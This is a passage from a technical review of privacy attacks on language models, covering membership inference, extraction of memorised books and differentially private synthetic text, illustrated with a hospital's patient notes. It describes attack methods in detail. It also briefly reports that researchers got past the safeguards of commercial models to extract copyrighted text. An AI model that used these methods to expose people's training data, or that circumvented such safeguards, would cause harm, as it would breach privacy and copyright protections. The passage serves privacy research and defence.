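Those attacks may fail because training leaves almost no trace of a document, or because they are bad at finding the trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested these explanations by running LiRA at a scale few attackers could match. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, so every document was a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the rest. The random split prevents systematic differences in date or topic between members and non-members.

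For their main test, they used 128 reference models per attack and trained each model for one pass over the data, with twenty tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. An 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC, and the billion-parameter model had one of the lowest, at 0.553. Larger models also had more training data in this test. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models leaked more.

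Using more reference models would not have improved the attack much. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.594 with four reference models to 0.678 with 64, but going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. LiRA clearly detected a signal that simpler attacks miss, but the signal was too weak to identify most documents.

Repetition had a larger effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset, the attack's AUC was 0.620. When they trained the same design for two passes over half the dataset, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. At the lowest false-positive rates, however, the attack identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

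### A coin flip for every document

The researchers in that study trained small models from scratch. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues instead repeated the last stage of an established training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand, then flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, except at the 0.2% of positions that Banaei and colleagues changed. That model is the ideal reference model mentioned earlier.

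The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not been trained on before. One document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. The table shows how the attack improves with the quality of the reference model. The last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect a whole collection, as explained below.

| What the attacker compares the loss with | AUC | Pairs needed for a collection |
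|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.519 | not reported |
| The public model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A rerun of the stage in a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the attack identifies few members at a 1% false-positive rate, because training lowers the loss a little on nearly all inserted documents instead of a lot on a few. The average difference within a pair is 0.0221, smaller than its standard deviation of 0.0309. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than 1% of the documents the attack flagged would actually be members.

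An attacker can raise the share of training documents detected from 3.8% to 8.8% by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise. Setting a separate threshold for each source instead raises it to 16.5%, but requires comparable non-members from that source. Combining the two methods raises it to 31.4%. Results also vary widely by kind of text. With separate thresholds but no noise correction, the attack detects 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and 5.5% of research papers from arXiv. Training lowered the loss by a similar amount on both, but the drop is easier to detect in the short, often formulaic posts because their scores vary less.

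The experiment also showed how a developer could be wrongly accused of training on a paper. Training on some arXiv papers lowered the loss on other arXiv papers, which were never inserted, by 0.0421 per token. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only another 0.0232. An author who finds that a model predicts their paper unusually well may therefore be seeing the effect of other papers in the same field. The only way to avoid this error is to compare the paper with similar ones that the developer cannot have used.

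### Collections and copies

An attacker can strengthen this weak evidence by averaging over many pairs, because averaging over n pairs divides the standard deviation by √n. With 13 pairs it falls from 0.0309 to 0.0086, which puts the average difference of 0.0221 about 2.6 standard deviations above zero. A test with a 5% false alarm rate requires only 1.64, so 13 pairs are enough to detect training on a collection four times in five. A publisher with a few dozen articles, and comparable unpublished ones, can therefore detect training far more reliably than the author of a single article.

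The comparison texts must closely resemble the texts being tested, though. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had not inserted with StackExchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers doesn't help, because the difference between the two sources does not average out.

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers into the training data several times, and the drop in loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

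| Copies in training | Drop in loss per token | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

An attacker with the twin thus starts to catch most members somewhere between four and eight copies. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, since each comes from about a hundred pairs and the threshold depends on one or two non-members. The ferry pilot's four discharge summaries share some details but are not identical, so they would probably be harder to detect than four exact copies.

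How much a model memorises a repeated text also depends on the size of the corpus and on when the copies appear in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters after inserting book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models memorised less when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorised them, but it retained more when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

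In OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect, yet ended up about as detectable as documents inserted near the end. Training adjusts the weights in large steps at the start of this stage, and the steps shrink towards zero by its end, so early documents leave a stronger trace that has more time to fade. A different schedule of step sizes could give a different result. When the model was later turned into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

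### Getting the text itself

In the usual test of extraction, researchers give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculate the probability of this continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the full continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts.

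Cooper and colleagues applied this test across the full text of 200 books, using 14 models with public weights. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. When prompted with the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated the rest almost word for word. Passages from a famous novel probably occur many times on the web, so this result is weak evidence about a text that occurs once.

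Commercial services try to block this kind of output, with mixed success. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around safeguards to extract the text from the Claude and GPT models. Settings differed between services, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

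A match has to be long to count as evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages written later. The model completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the later ones, which it cannot have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction therefore occurred because the text was predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the later passages turned out to be text that had been in the training data after all.

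*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book from plot summaries. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But the 85–90% figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each excerpt, while the accepted minimum is about 37 words. The study also lacks a control with books that the models had not trained on, so nobody can tell how much of the figure is coincidence. Cooper is right that it cannot support a claim about nearly whole books.

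An attacker may be unable to extract text that a model has demonstrably memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compares older books with newer ones by the same authors. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable passage of the newer book, which is good evidence of memorisation. Yet an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The test found almost no evidence of memorisation for *Killer Instinct*, another novel in the training data. Failing to extract a text is therefore not evidence that the model did not train on it.

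Hayes and colleagues also found that membership inference can succeed on documents that are hard to extract. They took the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, but the researchers could not realistically extract any of them. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. Across the sample, they found no correlation between how well the membership attack worked on a document and how easy the document was to extract.

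An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a 50-token passage has a loss of 2.0 per token without training and 1.9 with it. Training then makes the model about 150 (e⁵) times as likely to produce the passage, which may be enough for a membership attack, but the probability still rises only from about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴². The result may not hold for text with many copies, because the model was small and had processed each document once. In *Hubble*, both kinds of leakage grew with repetition, but at different rates. For Wikipedia passages in one of the larger models, Wei and colleagues could detect a difference in loss at four copies, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction only at sixteen. If a hospital prompts its model for patient notes and gets none back, an attacker may still be able to tell which notes were in the training data.

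### How far a failed attack reassures

The evidence is mostly reassuring for a document that occurs once in a large web corpus. LiRA with 128 reference models stayed below an AUC of 0.7, and an attacker with a better reference model for OLMo 2 than any real attacker could have could identify few individual documents. Real attackers also face difficulties that these experiments leave out. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA under more realistic conditions, on models trained on images and shopping records. The attacker had to set the threshold using only their own reference models, and at most 10% of the candidates were members. The share of accusations that were correct often fell sharply from nearly 100%, and the records flagged at the strictest thresholds changed from one training run to the next.

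This instability makes an accusation weak evidence of membership, but it is little comfort to a patient, because the hospital trains its model once and that run may happen to expose a record that most runs would have left hidden.

The results depend heavily on the attack, which is a stronger reason for caution. On the same OLMo 2 documents, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.519, while the comparison with the twin reached 0.767. Testing only the loss attack would have suggested that training left almost no trace. Correcting for noise then more than doubled the number of members identified, without further access to the model. Banaei and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's internal activations or gradients. Unlike differential privacy, the failure of one attack does not limit how well a better one could do.

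Unusual records may also be more exposed, but the evidence is mixed. The documents most exposed to LiRA in the C4 experiments tended to be longer and to contain rarer words, which would describe the ferry pilot's note. The easiest targets in attacks on OLMo 2 were short, formulaic posts. In both cases, training moved the loss on these documents by more than its usual variation, and nobody can tell whether this is true of a particular note just by reading it.

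The reassuring results also do not carry over to the hospital's generator. The hospital would fine-tune it on thousands of notes instead of billions of web pages, probably with several passes over the notes, and this would happen at the end of training. In the experiments above, a smaller corpus, repeated passes and late placement each tended to make text easier to detect.

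## How differentially private synthetic text is generated

To publish synthetic notes under differential privacy, the hospital must add randomness somewhere between the real notes and the published ones. It can add noise while training the generator, choosing among texts written by a public model, or picking each token, or it can add noise to a summary of the whole corpus. Anything produced from the real notes before the noise is added must stay inside the hospital. Later steps count as post-processing, provided that none of them reads the real notes again. Where the hospital adds the noise also determines whether a longer release weakens the privacy guarantee.

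### Noise in the training steps

A note's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each trainable weight, that shows how the loss on that note would change if the weight changed. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of notes and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An unusual note such as the ferry pilot's can have a very large gradient, and nothing limits how far it moves the weights. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, sets a limit by changing each training step:

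1. Draw a random batch of B notes and compute the gradient gᵢ of each note separately.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than a fixed length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Update the weights θ with a step of size η: θ ← θ − (η/B) · (Σ ḡᵢ + noise).

Adding or removing the ferry pilot's note now changes the sum by at most C, and the noise makes changes of that size hard to detect. Increasing σ lowers ε, but ε grows with each additional training step.

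In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) applied this method to film reviews, business reviews and news. They began each text with a short prefix naming the dataset and the label, such as "negative". After training, they gave the model a prefix with a random label and let it write the rest. They did not train the model to predict the prefix, because the noise would then have weakened the link between the label and the text.

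They also found that training fewer weights helps. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, which here had 20 million weights instead of 8 billion. This raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic text by up to 11 percentage points, probably because training adds noise to every trainable weight, while clipping caps the gradient's length regardless of the number of weights. With C and σ both set to 1, the noise has a typical length of about 89,000 for 8 billion weights and 4,500 for 20 million. The clipped gradients of 1,000 notes add up to a length of at most 1,000. Training can still succeed because the noise changes direction at every step and partly averages out, while the gradients keep pointing in similar directions.

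DP-SGD outputs the trained weights. Sampling notes from the model and filtering them by public criteria are post-processing, so the hospital can generate as many notes as it likes or publish the weights. Choosing the clipping length or the number of steps by testing on real notes uses private data, so it needs its own privacy accounting. Kurakin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tuning their downstream classifiers on synthetic text alone.

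Ponomareva and colleagues consider DP fine-tuning the best method for text quality if the holder has enough data and computing power. The noise still damages the language. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned open models on interviews with people who had known someone who died. The real interviews averaged 180 tokens. Synthetic interviews from three of the models averaged 184 to 203 tokens without differential privacy, but only 31, 68 and 105 at ε = 1. Grammar and variety of wording declined less sharply. A discharge summary shortened this much would lose most of its clinical detail.

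### Noise in a vote

DP-SGD requires access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not provide. Private evolution needs only the ability to send a model prompts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it from images to text under the name Aug-PE. In the hospital's case it would work like this:

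1. The hospital asks a public language model for many candidate notes, using prompts that contain nothing private.
2. An embedding model turns the real notes and the candidates into vectors. Each real note casts one vote, for the candidate whose vector is nearest.
3. The hospital adds bell-curve noise to every candidate's vote count, including counts of zero.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts and asks the language model to rephrase them or to fill in words that it has blanked out. The winners and their variations are the candidates in the next round.

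The language model receives only synthetic text, so an outside company can run it without receiving a patient's note.

The noise must be large enough to hide one note's vote. If the hospital removes the ferry pilot's note, one count falls by one and the others stay the same, so the largest possible change, called the sensitivity, is 1. If the hospital instead replaces the note with an empty record, two counts can change by one each, as *InvisibleInk* (2025) shows. The sensitivity is then √2, and the same ε requires 41% more noise.

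Each round uses the real notes again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Xie and colleagues prove that T rounds with noise of standard deviation σ give exactly the same privacy guarantee as one round with noise of standard deviation σ/√T. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a single round needs noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 votes, so each of ten rounds needs about 11.8.

Suppose there are 100 candidates. One describes pneumonia and receives 3% of the votes, and another describes a rarer condition and receives 1%. The table compares the hospital with a small clinic.

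| | Hospital, 10,000 notes | Clinic, 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the pneumonia candidate | 300 | 3 |
| Votes for the other candidate | 100 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise on each count | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Chance that the noisy counts rank the two correctly | almost 100% | 55% |

The noise is the same in both columns because it only has to hide one vote, however many others there are. At the hospital, the real difference of 200 votes is twelve times the typical noise in the difference between two counts. The real difference at the clinic is two votes, while the largest of 100 noise values is usually around 30, so the clinic's winner is almost random.

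Even with a large corpus, each candidate gets few votes if there are too many candidates. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 1.9 million reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, voted among 5,000 candidates, an average of about 390 votes per candidate. In another, 8,396 reviews of conference papers voted among 8,000 candidates, an average of about one vote per candidate. With as much noise as in the example above, most counts in the second experiment would contain far more noise than votes, although a few popular candidates could still stand out.

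Only the noisy counts carry information out of the private corpus. Ranking the candidates, rephrasing the winners and publishing them are post-processing. After the last vote, the hospital can generate any number of further variations without increasing ε, but another round of voting would increase it. The method also needs less computation than DP-SGD. Xie and colleagues needed 27 to 139 hours on a graphics processor to produce 100,000 synthetic Yelp reviews, depending on the number of variations, compared with 1,771 hours for DP fine-tuning of the same model.

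Private evolution can only choose among texts that the public model generates, so if the model never writes a note about lung inflammation caused by pigeons, voting cannot produce one. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes each round as relying on the hope that some new variations are closer to the private data than the old candidates.

Adding noise when selecting among candidate texts does not protect the release if the candidates come from private text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) has a model write several more abstract versions of each private record and adds noise when choosing among them. Its formal guarantee covers only this choice. If every version of a ferry pilot's note mentions pigeons, the chosen version will too, however much noise is added. A later step deletes the synthetic texts that most resemble the private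 records. This is not post-processing either, because it uses the private records again.

### Randomness in each token

In private prediction, a public model does read the real notes, and the hospital protects each token as the model writes it. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, divide the private texts into separate batches and put each text into its own prompt, with a request to write something similar. For every prompt in a batch, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token. Software clips the scores to a range from −c to c and averages them. It then draws one token at random, with probabilities proportional to

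exp(average score / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. The token goes into every prompt in the batch, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

The random draw provides the protection, so no step adds separate noise. For example, in a batch of s = 500 notes with c = 10 and τ = 2, adding the ferry pilot's note changes each average score by at most c/s = 0.02, so no token's probability can rise or fall by more than about 2%. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) uses the same method but sums the scores instead of averaging them.

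Each such token uses up privacy. After r tokens from a batch, the cost is

ρ = (r/2) · (c/(sτ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

For 500 tokens with these settings and δ = 0.00001, ε is 1.1. Generating text from more batches does not increase ε, because each note belongs to only one batch. This requires that a note's batch depend only on the note itself. If notes were instead numbered and assigned to batches in order, removing one would shift the others into different batches.

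With 10,000 notes, the hospital has twenty batches and can draw 500 tokens from each. The total, 10,000 tokens, is less text than four real discharge summaries of average length in MIMIC. Larger batches would allow more text, and a single batch of all 10,000 notes could yield 200,000 tokens at the same ε, but the hospital would then have to run the model on 10,000 prompts for each token.

Amin and colleagues generate more text from the same privacy budget by also running a prompt that contains no private text. If its predictions are close to those from the private prompts, the software draws the next token from the public prompt's predictions. The comparison uses private data, so it needs noise, but the privacy loss grows only when the software draws a private token. In highly structured records, as few as 20% of the tokens had to be private. The method produced thousands of examples at reasonable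 privacy levels, compared with fewer than ten for earlier private prediction methods.

Filtering the finished texts or training a classifier on them is post-processing, but generating another sentence from the same private prompts is not. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance how much text it needs, whereas a generator trained with DP-SGD can keep producing text.

### One noisy summary

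The hospital can also compute one protected summary of the corpus and use it to steer a public model. In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with the vectors that a language model computes as it processes text. For each private text, they average these vectors over all tokens and subtract the corresponding average for a synthetic text with the same label. The difference shows how real text departs from what the model would write unaided. They clip each difference to a maximum length C, average the results over n texts and add Gaussian noise. They then add the resulting "dataset vector" to the model's internal vectors at every token as it writes.

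For one layer of the model, the required standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (2C/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Because the formula divides by n, noise distorts the result more for small corpora, as it does in a vote. The experiments used C = 5.5 and n = 500 per label. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11 for each number in the vector. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used, has 4,096 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 6.8, while the average it is meant to protect is at most 5.5 long. With 5,000 texts per label, the noise would be only 0.68 long. The method steers four layers, and each layer's vector adds to the total ε.

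EPSVec uses the private texts a second time to choose two example texts for the prompt, through a noisy vote like the one in private evolution, with ε = 0.1. Once the vectors and examples exist, generating any number of texts of any length is post-processing. Discarding poor texts with a second language model is also post-processing, as long as that model has no access to the private texts.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how closely synthetic film reviews generated at ε = 5 matched real ones. Real reviews scored 89.3, EPSVec 72.3, the best private prediction method 14.9 and Aug-PE 0.5. Much of the difference comes from the choice of model. EPSVec scored 72.3 with a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant and writes more varied text. It scored 8.4 with the assistant version of the same model, which Aug-PE also used.

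In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) release a set of protected embeddings instead of a single direction. They embed the private texts, group similar embeddings into clusters and compute a noisy centre for each cluster with a differentially private algorithm. A diffusion language model then writes texts whose embeddings lie near these centres. The model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step, the software samples several versions of the text and picks the one whose embedding is nearest the target centre. It then erases some of the tokens that contribute least to the match and some to which the model assigns low probability, so that the model can rewrite them.

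The noisy centres are the only thing derived from the private texts that leaves the hospital. Cluster sizes and the assignment of notes to clusters stay inside, and the hospital fixes the number of clusters and the number of texts per centre before looking at the data. Everything the diffusion model does is therefore post-processing. The noise protects an average over many notes, so it can be much smaller than the noise needed to hide each note's embedding. However, a rare case like the ferry pilot's mostly disappears into the average.

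Guided diffusion has given promising results on medical abstracts. At ε = 1, a small model trained on its synthetic text predicted 32.7% of next tokens correctly, compared with 25.5% for DP fine-tuning and 22.2% for private evolution with the same diffusion model. Pang and colleagues give 34.6% as the ceiling for real text, but Xie and colleagues reached that figure with only 2,000 real abstracts, and 47.6% with all 75,316. Xie and colleagues also reached 32.4% with Aug-PE, a private evolution method, using GPT-3.5 as the generator, so guided diffusion's lead over private evolution may depend on which generator is used.

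The abstracts are also older than the diffusion models, which may have been trained on them. Pang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on conference reviews published after the models were released. With one diffusion model, guided diffusion scored 24.9 out of 100 for predicting the reviewers' ratings, compared with 20.1 for DP fine-tuning. With another, it scored 28.7, compared with 29.2.

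### Latent codes without private inputs

A generator that uses latent codes can still satisfy ordinary differential privacy, provided that the published text is not generated from the latent code of a private record. In *PrivCode++*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how this works for computer programs. Their private data pairs instructions with programs, and both may contain secrets, so they cannot prompt the generator with real instructions. But without a prompt, a generator tends to write repetitive or broken programs.

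During training, an encoder turns each private program into a latent code of 768 numbers. A decoder converts this code into eight artificial tokens, which replace a written prompt, and a small language model learns to write the program from them. A second encoder processes the instructions and helps the latent codes capture what each program is for. Training also pushes the latent codes towards a standard bell curve, so that random numbers drawn from it later will resemble real codes. All of these parts train with DP-SGD under a single ε.

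Liu and colleagues generate new programs by drawing latent codes from a standard normal distribution, so no private record affects the draw. The decoder and the small model turn each code into a program, a public model writes a matching instruction, and a filter discards programs that do not run or do not fit their instruction. A larger model then trains on the remaining pairs without added noise. Every step after DP-SGD is post-processing, so the larger model has the same guarantee as the small one. Encoding a private program and decoding the result would instead read private data again, and the DP-SGD guarantee would not cover the output.

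At ε = 4, one of the larger models solved 64.0% of a standard set of code-completion problems at the first attempt, compared with 32.9% when Liu and colleagues removed the latent codes. On problems stated as instructions, the gain from latent codes was much smaller, from 64.6% to 68.3%. The guarantee applies to one pair of instruction and code, cut to a maximum length, so a programmer who contributed many pairs has weaker protection.

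### What the noise costs in usefulness

For their SynBench benchmark, Sun and colleagues generated synthetic versions of nine specialised datasets, trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. One of the datasets, HoC, contains about 10,000 sentences from cancer research, and the classifier has to identify which of ten typical properties of cancer a sentence discusses. BERT-large, a widely used classifier, scored 71.7 out of 100 when trained on the real sentences. Always guessing the most common class scored 9.1. The table shows BERT-large's scores when trained on synthetic text.

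| Generator | No DP | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | 48.2 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Diffusion model trained with DP | 40.1 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| EPSVec | 29.1 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Aug-PE | 11.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 |

Replacing real sentences with synthetic ones from a fine-tuned model lowers the score by 23.5 points even without noise. Adding differential privacy removes nearly all the remaining advantage over guessing. EPSVec and the diffusion model (which trains on the private text, unlike the one in guided diffusion) keep somewhat more of it. Relaxing ε from 0.5 to 4 hardly helps any of these methods. Aug-PE does badly even without noise, so its main problem is that the public model does not generate suitable sentences.

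Results on reviews look far better. Xie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict Yelp star ratings, and accuracy was 66.8% when they trained on Aug-PE text at ε = 1, compared with 76.0% when they trained on 1.9 million real reviews. Kurakin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on their private synthetic reviews did about as well as, and sometimes better than, classifiers trained directly on the real reviews with DP-SGD.

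Most of this success comes from the public model. Xie and colleagues also tested text that GPT-3.5 wrote from public prompts alone, before they used any private records to select among samples. The table compares this text with the final Aug-PE text by the percentage of correct predictions on real text.

| Task | No private data | Aug-PE, ε = 1 | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 62.3 | 66.8 | 76.0 |
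| Type of business reviewed | 73.7 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Recommendation in a conference review | 42.0 | 43.1 | 50.8 |
| Research area of the reviewed paper | 34.4 | 41.9 | 65.1 |
| Next token in a medical abstract | 31.9 | 32.4 | 47.6 |

The private records add between 0.5 and 7.5 points. A model trained on much of the web can already write a typical angry restaurant review, and the classifier needs little else. Similarly, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a classifier trained on film reviews generated without any private data reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for one trained on real reviews. On HoC, the public model evidently captures much less of how the labels relate to the sentences, so the generator has to learn this from the private data, and the noise makes that harder.

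Corpus size also matters, at least for DP-SGD. On 1.9 million Yelp reviews at ε = 1, Xie and colleagues' version of DP fine-tuning gave 68.7% accuracy on star ratings. On 8,396 conference reviews, the same method and model gave 32.1% accuracy on recommendations, about the same as always choosing the most common recommendation. HoC is closer in size to the conference review corpus.

Fine distinctions between labels are also harder to preserve. At ε = 1, classifiers trained on Çano and Habernal's synthetic interviews identified the cause of death with 84% to 87% accuracy, compared with 89% for real interviews. On book summaries with 227 genres, accuracy was about 10%, compared with 31% to 40% for synthetic text made without differential privacy.

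Another possible explanation is that the generators had already seen the reviews during pretraining. Sun and colleagues found that text quality under differential privacy was higher for datasets that overlapped more with web training data. But when they made private versions of HoC using increasing numbers of sentences the generator had already trained on, classifier performance rose by at most 3.4%. Kurakin and colleagues got good results even after removing every matching passage of 50 or more tokens from the pretraining data. General familiarity with reviews therefore probably matters more than memory of particular ones. Model size may also explain some of the gap, since the HoC scores for three of the four methods come from a generator with only a billion parameters.

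The hospital's task most resembles SynBench's test on MIMIC discharge summaries. In that test, a medical version of BERT scored 76.3 with real notes, 70.7 with synthetic notes from ordinary fine-tuning and 62.3 with synthetic notes from DP fine-tuning at ε = 1. Guessing the most common class scored 52.5, so the DP notes kept about two fifths of the real notes' advantage over guessing. However, the test grouped the billing codes into 21 broad categories. A working coding program has to distinguish thousands of codes, many of which appear in only a few notes, and the noise hides such rare patterns most thoroughly.

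## What attackers recover from released synthetic text

An attacker who has only the published synthetic notes cannot compute the model's loss on the ferry pilot's note, and has to look for that note's influence on the synthetic ones. Training mixes this influence with that of thousands of other notes, and sampling adds randomness.

### Scoring a note against a release

Meeus and colleagues replace the missing generator with a crude language model built from the release. It predicts each word from the word before it by counting pairs. The probability that word w follows word v is

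P(w | v) = (C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

Here C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs in the release, C(v) is the number of times v occurs, and V is the number of distinct words. Adding 1 keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. Suppose "racing" occurs 40 times in the synthetic notes and the vocabulary has 20,000 words. If "pigeons" never follows it, the pair has a probability of 1 in 20,040. If "pigeons" follows it three times, the probability is four times as high. The score of the ferry pilot's note is the product of the probabilities of all its pairs. This is an n-gram model with n = 2.

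The attacker can also embed the note and every synthetic note, then average the note's similarity to the 25 closest synthetic ones. This could in principle detect a paraphrase that shares no wording with the original.

Either score needs calibrating, as a raw loss does, because an ordinary note resembles any release, even one generated without it. Much as in LiRA, the attacker builds several reference sets, adds the target note to half of them, and checks whether the note's score on the real release is higher than its average score on these sets. An attacker with similar real notes can use them directly as reference sets. One who can also run the hospital's generation procedure can first turn each set into a synthetic release, so the comparison includes the distortions generation introduces. An attacker with only the release has to use the raw score.

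### Canaries with an ordinary beginning

Meeus and colleagues tested these attacks with canaries, which are artificial records that an auditor inserts into the private data to see whether they leak. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, without differential privacy on film reviews, news articles and pairs of short sentences. For each dataset they made 1,000 canaries and inserted about half of them, twelve times each.

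The pair-counting attack reached a best AUC of 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs. Attackers who could read the model's output probabilities reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.999. In a further test, a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

Hardly any of a canary's wording reached the release intact. In one experiment on film reviews, the release contained about 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs when the canary was in the training data and 28.0 when it was not. Runs of eight words almost never appeared in either case. The attack still had an AUC of 0.76 on these canaries because it used many small changes in how often one word followed another. A search for copied sentences would have missed these changes. Embedding similarity mostly missed them too, with an AUC of at most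 0.63 in the main tests.

Canaries that work well for auditing a model can work poorly for auditing the synthetic text it generates. Models memorise improbable text most strongly, so auditors of models often use near-random strings. Meeus and colleagues found that as canaries became less predictable, the attack on the model kept improving, but the attack on the released text improved only at first and then fell towards chance. The model may have memorised a random string, but when prompted for a film review, it gives the string's first words almost no probability, so it almost never generates the rest.

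Their solution is a canary that begins with words from a real record and ends with improbable ones. Sampling can easily produce the beginning, and the model memorises the ending. The table shows the AUC of the pair-counting attack on canaries that each occur sixteen times in the training data. All the artificial canaries have 50 words and the same average predictability.

| Length of the ordinary beginning | Film reviews | News |
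|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| The whole record is real | 0.741 | 0.676 |

With about 1,000 canaries, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.016. The mixed design clearly outperforms wholly artificial canaries on film reviews, but its lead over real text could be due to chance. The ferry pilot's note resembles a mixed canary because it begins like every other discharge summary and then turns to racing pigeons.

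When Meeus and colleagues trained the generator with DP-SGD at ε = 8, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is about chance. The canaries in this test were wholly artificial and had scored only 0.53 to 0.65 without differential privacy, so there was little leakage to remove. But each canary occurred twelve times, and group privacy gives twelve copies an ε of 96. A bound that loose guarantees effectively nothing, so the noise protected these canaries far better than the guarantee required.

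### Real records, inserted once

Results for a canary that occurs twelve times are weak evidence about the risk to a patient whose note occurs once. In SynBench, Sun and colleagues attacked real records, choosing outliers whose embeddings were unusually far from the rest. For each generator and privacy level, they made 100 private datasets, each with a 50% chance of containing a target record, and generated a synthetic release from each. They then scored the target with an n-gram model of the release and subtracted its average score under four reference models, two of which included the target.

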